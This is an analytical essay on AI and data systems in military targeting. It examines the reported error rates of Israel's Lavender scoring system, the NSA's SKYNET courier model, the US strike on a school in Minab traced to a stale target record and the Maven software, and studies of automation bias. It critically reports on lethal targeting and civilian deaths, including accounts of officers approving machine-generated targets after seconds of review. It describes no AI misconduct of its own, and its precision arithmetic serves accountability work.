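A different problem arises when developers have no confirmed civilians to learn from. Human Rights Watch describes positive-unlabelled learning, a method that starts from a list of known militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. If a model treats the second group as civilians, its score estimates the chance that a person is on the list, not the chance that they are a militant. If the list covers a random fifth of all militants, even a person whose data leave no doubt that they are a militant should score only about 0.2. Developers could multiply the scores by five, but only if they knew that the list covered a fifth. The known militants are also not a random sample, since an intelligence service learns first about those who are senior or careless with their phones.

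The direct way to check calibration is to take a random sample of people at each score and establish who they are by other means. This is slow, and may be impossible for some people. Even with perfect calibration, a person who scores 90 has a one in ten chance of being a civilian, and calibration does not determine how much doubt the law allows.

### Lavender according to +972 Magazine

The most detailed public account of a system that rates people is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). It relies mainly on testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the Gaza war and used AI to generate targets. The Guardian's article uses the same six accounts, so it does not independently confirm them.

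The officers said that in earlier wars the army allowed only senior commanders to be bombed at home, and investigated each one individually. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, it extended that permission to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever their rank. Lavender was meant to find these tens of thousands of people, many of whom Israeli intelligence had never tracked.

Lavender reportedly rated almost everyone in Gaza, a territory of 2.3 million people, from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then looked for similar people in the rest of the population. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, describes a "target machine" of this kind without naming Lavender. The book's examples of incriminating traits include being in a WhatsApp group with a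 known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often.

War can make traits such as frequent phone changes less informative. One officer pointed out that during the fighting people in Gaza constantly changed phones, lost them or gave them to relatives. If a model learned in calmer times that changing phones often suggests someone is a militant, displacement and bombing will raise the scores of ordinary families.

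A source who had worked with the army's data science team said that the term "Hamas operative" was used loosely in training Lavender, and that the training examples included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. The source expected Lavender to mark other civilians whose communications resembled those of these employees, as the model in the earlier example marked rescue workers.

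About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly checking that the target was a man. The army assumed that any woman on the list was an error, because the armed wings have no female members.

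That check removes women marked by mistake, but it can't show whether a marked man is a civilian. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or another man.

At its peak the system marked about 37,000 people. B. said the number kept changing because it depended on what the army counted as a Hamas operative, and that a broad definition filled the list with police officers and civil defence workers. He also said that when targets ran short, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If that is accurate, the army lowered the threshold to meet the demand for targets, and by the arithmetic above, the people this added would have included a larger share of civilians than those already on the list.

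### What "10 per cent error" could mean

The reported 90 per cent accuracy is most naturally read as precision, since the staff drew their sample from people whom Lavender had already marked. On that reading, 10 per cent of the people marked were errors, so 3,700 out of 37,000 were not affiliated with Hamas.

Lavender's 10 per cent error figure can't be its false-positive rate, which is the share of the civilians it rated that it wrongly marked. If that share had been 10 per cent, the list would have contained more than 200,000 people, or more than 100,000 if Lavender had rated only half of Gaza's residents. With 3,700 errors among more than two million civilians, the false-positive rate would be below 0.2 per cent, which sounds excellent even though 10 per cent of the people on the same list would be there by mistake.

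If the staff checked 300 people and found 90 per cent correct, the system's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 87 to 93 per cent because of sampling error. On a list of 37,000, that means between about 2,400 and 5,000 errors. This range assumes that the staff judged each case correctly. If they had relied on the same phone records as the system, they would probably have shared some of its mistakes.

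The threshold matters more, because the sample measured precision only at the threshold in use that day, and the officers describe later changes. Suppose the list held 27,000 people, 10 per cent of them errors, and a lower threshold then added 10,000 people, 40 per cent of them errors. The list would then have 6,700 errors among 37,000 people, or 18 per cent, but officers might still quote the old figure. The 90 per cent figure is also an average over the list, not each person's chance of being a militant. The case against somebody just above the threshold is weaker than the case against somebody with the highest rating.

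It is also unclear what counted as correct. The magazine describes the sample as a test of affiliation with Hamas, which also runs Gaza's civil administration. B. took the result to mean that 10 per cent did not belong to the *military wing*. If the staff counted civil defence workers as affiliated, the share of civilians on the list was higher than 10 per cent.

Finally, the figure covers only the people marked, not those near them. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A strike on a correctly identified militant would count as a success in the sample even if it killed his whole family.

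B. defended the system by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may be right, but checking this would require an error rate for human analysts working on the same kind of target, and the officers did not give one.

### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it is a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied having any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

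A longer IDF explanation, last updated in October 2026, adds that the IDF regularly updates the database and verifies the data, and that a person's presence in it can never be the sole basis for treating them as a target. The rules also require a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each strike, which contradicts the officers' account of a fixed allowance per militant.

The IDF's directives require an analyst to examine each case independently, but some units could have ignored that rule, so the directives do not disprove what the officers said they did. Testimony from six unnamed officers also can't establish what happened across a whole army, so Wolf uses the magazine's account only as an illustration and does not assume that it is accurate.

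The dispute over prediction is harder to explain in this way. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which the head of AI at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". In footage of the presentation that +972 Magazine obtained, he says his team ranks the results and sets a threshold, and that people make the decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool is either Lavender or another built on the same technology. If it is another, the IDF could be right about Lavender and still have a system that scores people, although it denied having any such system in its statement to the Guardian.

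Elliott (2024), in *Expedient or Reckless?*, argues that the two sides are largely compatible because the IDF describes what it designed the tools to do, while the officers describe how people used them under pressure. He notes that the air force reported striking 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, which left little time for careful review. This figure is weak evidence about Lavender because it covers targets of every kind, some of which the army had probably approved long before, and because the officers date the blanket approval of Lavender's lists to about ten days later. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied beneath the article that Elliott had accepted anonymous claims uncritically and that armies do not need a lawyer to review every target file.

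### The Washington Post's account

A second investigation, published in December 2024, supports +972 Magazine's account of the scoring. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024) drew on interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and on documents that The Washington Post had obtained. Three people said that Lavender gives each person a percentage score for how likely they are to belong to a militant group, based on traits such as shared WhatsApp groups and frequent changes of address.

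The newspaper describes more variation in the checks. Analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a target proposed by Lavender or the Gospel. Before the war, a rule required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to confirm a Lavender prediction, but the army reduced this to one at the start of the war. Poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without any corroboration, and at times the only check was whether the target was male. One person thought halving the work was acceptable in a war, but said that "they sometimes cut all the work".

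Both accounts include the male-only check, but +972 Magazine presents it as the standard procedure for junior militants early in the war, and The Washington Post as something that happened at times. The difference greatly affects how long the checks would take. The Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If 100 of them were on duty at once and did nothing else, they could check 37,000 people in about two hours at 20 seconds each. The same work would take 18.5 hours at three minutes each and 77 days at five hours each.

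The effect of dropping a human source can be estimated with the earlier example of one million adults. Suppose a human source confirms 80 per cent of the fighters on the list and wrongly confirms 10 per cent of the civilians, and a second source makes mistakes independently of the first.

| Confirmation required | Fighters left on the list | Civilians left on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
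| None | 18,000 | 9,800 | 65% |
| One human source | 14,400 | 980 | 94% |
| Two human sources | 11,520 | 98 | 99% |

In this example, each source the army drops multiplies the number of wrongly marked civilians by ten. It also marks thousands more fighters, so a commander short of targets might want to drop one. The percentages are invented, and informants who repeat the same rumour would do much less to prevent errors.

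The IDF told the newspaper that its tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. But according to a former senior official, reports to commanders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a human source. A commander reading such a report could not have known that a base-rate problem might apply.

One soldier described another threshold, based on how many people remained around the target. For a campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, his unit estimated the share of residents still there by dividing the number of phones connected to a nearby tower by the number of people thought to live in the district. If the share was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light, and the case could go to a commander.

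He objected that the formula ignored children without phones and people whose phones had flat batteries. Suppose a district has 4,000 residents, half of them children, and the tower registers 800 phones. The formula gives 20 per cent and a green light. But if half of the adults still there have no power, the 800 phones represent 1,600 adults. If a similar number of children remain, about 3,200 people are still in the district, or 80 per cent of its residents. Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity supply, so flat batteries were a foreseeable problem.

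### SKYNET

Documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) give actual error rates for a system that rated people. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015) reproduces a June 2012 presentation that the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked. SKYNET was a programme that analysed phone records from Pakistan to find couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The records showed who called whom, when and from where, but not what they said. Analysts used the records to compute 80 features for each phone, such as how often it travelled and whether its user kept swapping SIM cards.

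The analysts had only seven known courier phones. In each round of the test, they held one back, trained a model on the other six, and checked how highly it scored the held-out phone compared with 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones, which they assumed belonged to people of no interest. The best model trained on these couriers alone had a false-positive rate of 0.18 per cent at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. The analysts then added phones from intelligence reports containing the word "courier" if the phones' travel looked interesting. This reduced the false-positive rate to 0.008 per cent.

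The NSA ran its models on about 55 million phones, so even these low rates mean 99,000 false positives at 0.18 per cent and 4,400 at 0.008 per cent. Grothoff and Porup (2016), in *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people*, give 15,000 for the lower rate because they apply it to Pakistan's whole population.

If 1,000 of the 55 million users were couriers, which is a guess and probably too high, the system would find 500 of them. About 10 per cent of the users it flagged would be couriers at the lower false-positive rate, and 0.5 per cent at the higher one.

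The rates are uncertain because they are based on small counts. A rate of 0.008 per cent in a sample of 100,000 means eight phones, and a miss rate of 50 per cent among seven couriers means three or four phones. If the model found four of the seven, its true detection rate could plausibly be between about 20 and 90 per cent.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who has testified at war crimes tribunals, told Grothoff and Porup that the evaluation would be worthless if the NSA had tested the model on the records it was trained on. The slides partly address this concern by showing that the analysts held back each courier in turn, but they do not make clear whether the same 100,000 random phones were used for both training and testing. Ball also objected that the seven couriers came from a known group and that a model trained on them will overlook couriers who behave differently, a problem that separate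 test data would not fix.

Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already under surveillance, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. Such a list may be useful to an agency looking for leads, but it would be a terrible way to choose people to kill. Even if all 21 phones belonged to couriers, the ranking would not establish whether the other 479 did.

George Danezis, a computer scientist at University College London, noted that the model would do much better if the NSA applied it only to people close to known suspects. In a hypothetical group of 50,000 such contacts that included 500 couriers, the model with the 0.18 per cent false-positive rate would mark 250 couriers and 89 others, a precision of 74 per cent. That figure is probably too high, because couriers' friends and relatives are more likely than random Pakistanis to travel and phone like couriers.

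The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slide labels him a member of al-Qaeda. He "absolutely" denied this to The Intercept (2015), and said that contact with such people was part of a journalist's work. The label did not come from SKYNET, because he already had a number in a US terrorism database. The program did find someone who moved and communicated like a courier, as a reporter who meets al-Qaeda's leaders would. A proxy feature can therefore identify behaviour correctly and still be wrong about allegiance.

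#### Did the output lead to strikes?

Grothoff and Porup suggest that SKYNET may have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people, though they concede that nobody outside the government knows what happened after the program marked someone. They cite Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA, who said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". The Intercept reported that metadata often helped to identify drone targets. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's questions about how it used information on people SKYNET identified.

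The presentation describes its results as preliminary and does not mention strikes. The number of drone deaths also makes it less likely that the list served directly as a kill list. Grothoff and Porup quote figures of between 2,500 and 4,000 people killed by US drones in Pakistan from 2004 to early 2016, while even the better model would have wrongly marked 4,400 people in a single run. Couriers can also be more useful alive, as when the CIA found bin Laden's hiding place by tracking one.

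According to Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones*, such analysis was much more likely one of several sources that fed into human decisions. This is the most plausible reading, but a high score could still have been the deciding factor in individual cases. An American journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued over an alleged US attempt to kill him. According to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*, the judge dismissed the case after the government invoked state secrets.

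## Outdated target records and the strike on the school in Minab

A system like SKYNET infers who a person is from indirect signs, and its errors come from that inference. A target database instead stores what an analyst once established about a place. An entry that was correct when the analyst made it can still lead to a strike on civilians years later if the place has since changed.

### How a record goes stale

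When the occupants of a military site move out, the site's entry in the database that target planners use stays the same until someone notices the move, realises that the site is on file, and corrects the entry.

Suppose a database correctly lists 1,000 military sites, and each year 1 per cent of those still in military use pass to civilians. If nobody updates the entries, the share that is wrong after t years is 1 − 0.99^t, which is about 96 entries after ten years and 182 after twenty. American target data on Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting.

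Every program that reads an outdated entry repeats the error. If the former ammunition depot that now houses a food charity is still listed as a depot, the map software displays a depot, the ranking software gives it the priority of a depot, and the software that estimates civilian harm assumes that few people are inside. The commander sees three results that agree, but all of them come from one entry. A classifier may at least return a lower score for an unfamiliar picture, whereas a database returns the same label however old the entry is, with no sign of its age unless the designers make it visible. Even a recent date can be misleading, because a reviewer may confirm an entry without looking at new images of the site.

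The main US database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, is years behind schedule in replacing it with an automated system called MARS. At least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to the official target database, so an analyst can record a change in one of them without affecting the list that planners use.

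The DIA also updates some entries more often than others. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the agency, which paid more attention to China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

### From naval base to school

Minab is a city in southern Iran, near the Strait of Hormuz. The building that housed its Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school once belonged to a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the building and the base as one compound. Images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

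The New York Times found other changes in satellite images. The watchtowers near the building were gone, there were three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt, and the walls were blue and pink. A 2018 image shows a football pitch and playground markings, according to *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026), an article about a Bloomberg investigation. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Some pupils were children of Guard officers from the base next door, but that does not make a school a military target.

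In 2019, at least one American analyst noted that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but did so in a tool that had no link to the target database. This account comes from press reports cited in a letter of 13 July 2026 to the Pentagon, published by the U.S. Senate (2026). A US official gave the Associated Press a similar account, saying that the discovery was not shared widely enough among the agencies and that the people who developed the targets did not know the building was a school. According to The Decoder, the building came up for review several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

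### From the list to the strike

The DIA's data still coded the building as military when US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters in charge of the war, prepared its strikes on Iran. People briefed on investigators' preliminary findings told The New York Times that Centcom officers used that data to create the coordinates for the strike.

Intelligence officers are supposed to check older DIA data against imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, its age can't fully explain the mistake, because an image from about 2019 would have been newer than the 2018 image that shows the playground. Either nobody looked closely at the building, or someone did and trusted the label more than the image.

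Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated alerts to re-verify outdated intelligence. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN report by Cohen, reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts for "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war. Two of the sources said that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. American doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone started vetting for Minab, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

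Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote in a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school had been on "lists of verified targets". If the lists did describe it as verified, an officer later in the targeting process would have had little reason to ask how old the evidence was.

28 February was a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. When the school's staff heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., they phoned parents to collect their children, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike that killed*. State media announced at 10:15 that schools were closing. One father fetched his ten-year-old son, drove to a supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later. Munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound, and the school collapsed.

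Torpey writes that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, while the Associated Press could not establish how many missiles hit it. The New York Times attributes the damage to a precision strike. The missiles therefore seem to have hit where Centcom aimed them, and nothing published so far suggests a faulty sensor or a navigation error.

### The number of dead

Published totals range from 156, the figure that O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gave in November, to 182.

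| Origin of the figure | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian officials in March, cited by The New York Times | at least 175 | most |
| Iranian state media, cited by the Associated Press | 168 | not given |
| Iranian state media, cited by Cohen | 182 | 168 |
| Airwars, cited by the Associated Press | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| O'Connor | 156 | 120 |

The count by Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, is the best documented because it is based on names. The group identified 123 children, all aged 13 or younger, and 34 adults, 26 of whom worked at the school. It estimates that another 95 to 111 people were injured.

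The table gives 168 both as the total number of deaths and as the number of children killed. The first is more plausible, because the second would mean that only 14 adults died, and Airwars has named 34.

### What Maven did

In March, investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause and that a common kind of human error was more likely. The newspaper also reported that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, works with the Maven Smart System to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, goes further and says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets through Maven on the first day, but neither account shows that Claude proposed the school.

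Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to Maven. It relied on officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, who cited bad intelligence, outdated satellite imagery and too much reliance on Maven. According to Torpey's summary of their account, staff entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, but it isn't clear why.

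The officials' account suggests that Maven "recommended" the site by selecting it from a set of candidates, not by discovering it itself, perhaps by mistaking a school for a barracks in a satellite picture. The site was already on file as a Guard facility when it entered Maven. Selecting it on the first day of a war might have been sensible if it had been a real naval base.

A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data.

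This reply is compatible with most of what the officials said. Software can work as its makers intended and still contribute to a bad decision if its users believe it checks something it doesn't. Palantir has since added a function that looks for inconsistencies in the underlying intelligence, so such a check was technically possible. This does not show that anyone had asked for it before the strike. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely request such features and therefore don't get them.

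The CNN and Bloomberg accounts are harder to reconcile. CNN's sources said that software did warn that the data was old and that commanders overrode the warning, while Bloomberg's said that users wrongly assumed software would warn them. Both could be true if the alerts appeared in the platform where analysts develop targets but not in the Maven display that other officers used. Someone looking at Maven might then have taken the lack of a warning to mean that the record was current. No public evidence confirms this explanation.

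All these sources are anonymous, and some may have reasons to shift blame. Officials who stress reliance on Maven make the commanders' choices look less important, while Palantir has a commercial interest in the opposite conclusion.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

The Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90 per cent over recent years, to fewer than 20 people, according to Bloomberg's sources. Centcom's team fell from ten people to one. No one on these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

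The cuts also affected the Pentagon's no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and mosques. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told the Associated Press that staff there already knew the list was out of date. Their work on updating it stopped when Hegseth cut the size of the office. An outdated no-strike list is dangerous in combination with an outdated target database, because a school can be missing from the list and still appear as a barracks in the database.

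The cuts may explain why nobody caught the error in the Minab entry in 2026. One person would have had to examine all of the first 1,000 targets, whereas a team of ten would have had about 100 each, which is a lot but possible with a few weeks' notice. The cuts cannot explain the original error, because the analyst's remark went astray in 2019 and Congress did not order the centre's creation until late 2022.

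### The unpublished inquiry

By 11 March the United States had opened a formal investigation, after a preliminary assessment found it at fault, according to *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). An officer from outside Centcom led the inquiry and submitted a report in April. In May the head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). The Pentagon had not released the findings by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared.

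Cohen's sources also criticised Centcom for not ordering the third stage of the usual damage assessment, in which the DIA reviews all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced that stage. The official attributed the delay after April to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes.

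President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. In July he said old intelligence or an American mistake might have played a part, but he doubted there could ever be a conclusive report. A UN fact-finding mission has since accused the United States of a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, so the account of the causes still relies on leaks and satellite images.

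### Which link failed

Based on the public evidence, the strike resulted from bad reference data, not bad training data. The building's entry was wrong before any model processed it, and one analyst with access to the right database could have corrected it in 2019.

The first failure was the missing link between the analyst's remark and the target database, which meant that nobody who planned the strike knew what the analyst had noticed. The second, if CNN's sources are right, was the decision to go ahead without re-verifying old records. This second failure matters more for other targets. A working link would have saved this school because an analyst happened to have noticed it, but re-verification would also have protected buildings whose change of use nobody had recorded.

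Bloomberg's sources blame the pace of the opening attack, which hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, for leaving less time to confirm each one. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Kaine's letter describes the targets of the initial strikes as preselected. If an analyst needs an hour to compare a site with recent images, 50 analysts can check 1,000 sites in 20 hours of work each. Some sites would take much longer, but commanders could have struck those later. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

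### Would it have happened without AI?

The record was out of date for reasons unrelated to AI. The fence went up by 2016, a year before the Pentagon began Project Maven. Trump had also made Iran's navy a priority in the war, which made a base of the Guard's navy an obvious target. Human planners might well have put the compound on a target list for the first day without software to rank it.

The Minab strike has a close precedent. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and wrongly identified the building as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because its staff were "spread thin". In March, The New York Times compared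 the two strikes. The embassy bombing shows that people can trust a bad record even when no AI system recommends it.

O'Connor mentions an older case, the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The parallel is weaker because the error came from an overwhelmed crew misinterpreting live information, not from an outdated database entry.

These precedents show that such an error is possible without AI, but not that this one would have happened anyway. Without Maven, the staff could not have expected it to find outdated records. They might have checked the site themselves, or they might have assumed, like the planners in 1999, that another agency had done it. Slower work on the target list might also have delayed the strike on the compound, perhaps giving someone time to look it up on Google Maps. But planners working by hand would have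 read the same entry, and the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings could have done so just as easily without Maven.

The strike could probably have happened without AI, but AI may have made it more likely. How much more likely depends on what users saw in Maven and what they would have done without Maven. The unpublished report may include this information.

AI's effect on the number of such errors is clearer. If the share of stale records stays the same and nobody rechecks them, a staff that strikes ten times as many targets will hit about ten times as many wrong sites. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can "speed up that type of error" if it merely copies existing procedures. It isn't publicly known how many other entries on the list of 28 February were as old as the one for Minab. If a stale entry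 had led to a strike on an empty warehouse, the mistake probably wouldn't have been investigated.

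## Why operators accept or reject machine advice

Some users of Maven reportedly expected it to flag stale records. If they left the Minab entry unchecked because no warning appeared, they showed automation bias, which psychologists have studied since the early 1990s. Automation bias means giving automated advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to fail to act because no alert came (an error of omission). An analyst makes an error of commission by approving the flour warehouse as a "rocket store" although the footage shows sacks of flour. An analyst who sees rockets through an open door but does nothing, because the software has not marked the building, makes an error of omission. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, rejecting automated advice that is good enough to follow.

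An analyst who follows wrong advice is not necessarily biased. If a system is right 95 times in 100 and the analyst has no other evidence, following it is sensible, even in the five cases where it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) therefore limits the term "automation bias" to cases where the person had access to evidence against the advice. It calls the bias weak if the person never looks at that evidence, and strong if the person looks at it and follows the system anyway.

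Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong bias is an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in samples, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 cases, the experts replaced their own estimate with the AI's. This improved the result 29 times and made a correct estimate wrong 38 times. The experiment did not control for how confident the experts were, so some may have deferred because they were unsure. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is excessive if it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the user feels. That is a fair test of the outcome, but an unsure expert who defers to a usually reliable system may still have acted reasonably.

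### The 1999 flight experiment

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment in 1999. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could fail, but said the gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

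| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced events missed, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | does not apply |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students did better overall with the aid, giving about 11 more correct responses at the 88 events where it worked and about six fewer at the 12 where it failed. At those rates, an aid would do more harm than good if it failed at more than about one event in five. This is only a rough guide, since people would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often. In targeting, the consequences of the two kinds of error also differ far more than those of pressing two wrong buttons.

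The students believed that the aid missed some events, estimating that it announced 81 per cent of them when it actually announced 94 per cent. A general warning that a system makes mistakes is therefore not enough to make people catch them.

Professional pilots also followed false advice in a flight simulation. Nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire message, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). The experimenters had reminded them that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said the message alone was not enough reason to shut down an engine.

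### Why people follow wrong advice

#### Saved effort

Following advice takes less work than checking it. Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment on electronic prescribing in which medical students with decision-support software looked up less of the information that could have exposed its mistakes. Such software is also meant to save effort, so people are bound to check less than they would without it.

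Operators should sometimes leave a task entirely to the machine. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots, who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the computer sets the angle more reliably. But a launch is a narrow task that the Navy has repeated many times, whereas a targeting system may have to assess a kind of building that its developers never tested it on.

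#### A record of past accuracy

People check a system less after it has worked well for a while. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulator while software monitored it for malfunctions. The software's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants whose software had constant reliability were much worse at noticing malfunctions it had missed. The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task.

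*Automation bias and verification complexity*, a later review of 40 studies by Lyell and Coiera (2017), reports that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), *What is Human in Judgment?*). A more accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its users may catch a smaller share of them.

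A study by Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong advice made radiologists much less accurate. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent, and that of the very experienced fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the study cannot show how much those ten contributed to the drop.

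This matters for systems with flawed training data because their errors tend to cluster. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 950 about familiar kinds of site and 50 about a kind missing from its training data, such as flour depots with covered trucks. If 98 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second are correct, the system is right 94 per cent of the time overall, but 40 of its 59 errors concern the unfamiliar kind of site.

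An analyst who expects the system to be right 94 per cent of the time is correct on average but badly wrong about the flour depots. Experience may not correct this, because even an analyst who carefully checks 20 random recommendations has a 36 per cent chance of seeing no unfamiliar cases. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (2019) describes the same danger in hospitals. In its example, a usually reliable system gives a high-confidence prediction of low cancer risk for a case unlike its training data, and a busy doctor stops considering alternatives.

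The record itself may also be too good, because an unchecked strike on a false positive can count as a success.

#### Displays that hide uncertainty

A display can make advice look more certain than it is. An Israeli soldier described a green light for strikes in northern Gaza. That light would have looked the same whether the software estimated that 24 per cent of residents remained or 2 per cent.

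Showing operators the system's confidence may not help much. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment on controlling uncrewed vehicles in which people used the advice no more accurately or quickly when they were shown this information. Earlier experiments had found that graded alarms helped, perhaps because their participants had another task and less time to check. If the training data are flawed, the system's confidence may be wrong too, as it was in the Air Force test.

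Explanations also have a mixed record. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 studies, about a third of them from health care, with 19,774 participants in total. In one study, radiologists saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. The maps improved their accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged false diagnoses when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) describes a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which systematically biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points and image-based explanations gave no significant protection. A heat map over the flour warehouse might highlight the covered trucks, and an analyst who already associates such trucks with rockets would then take the model's mistake for evidence.

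#### Evidence too complex to check

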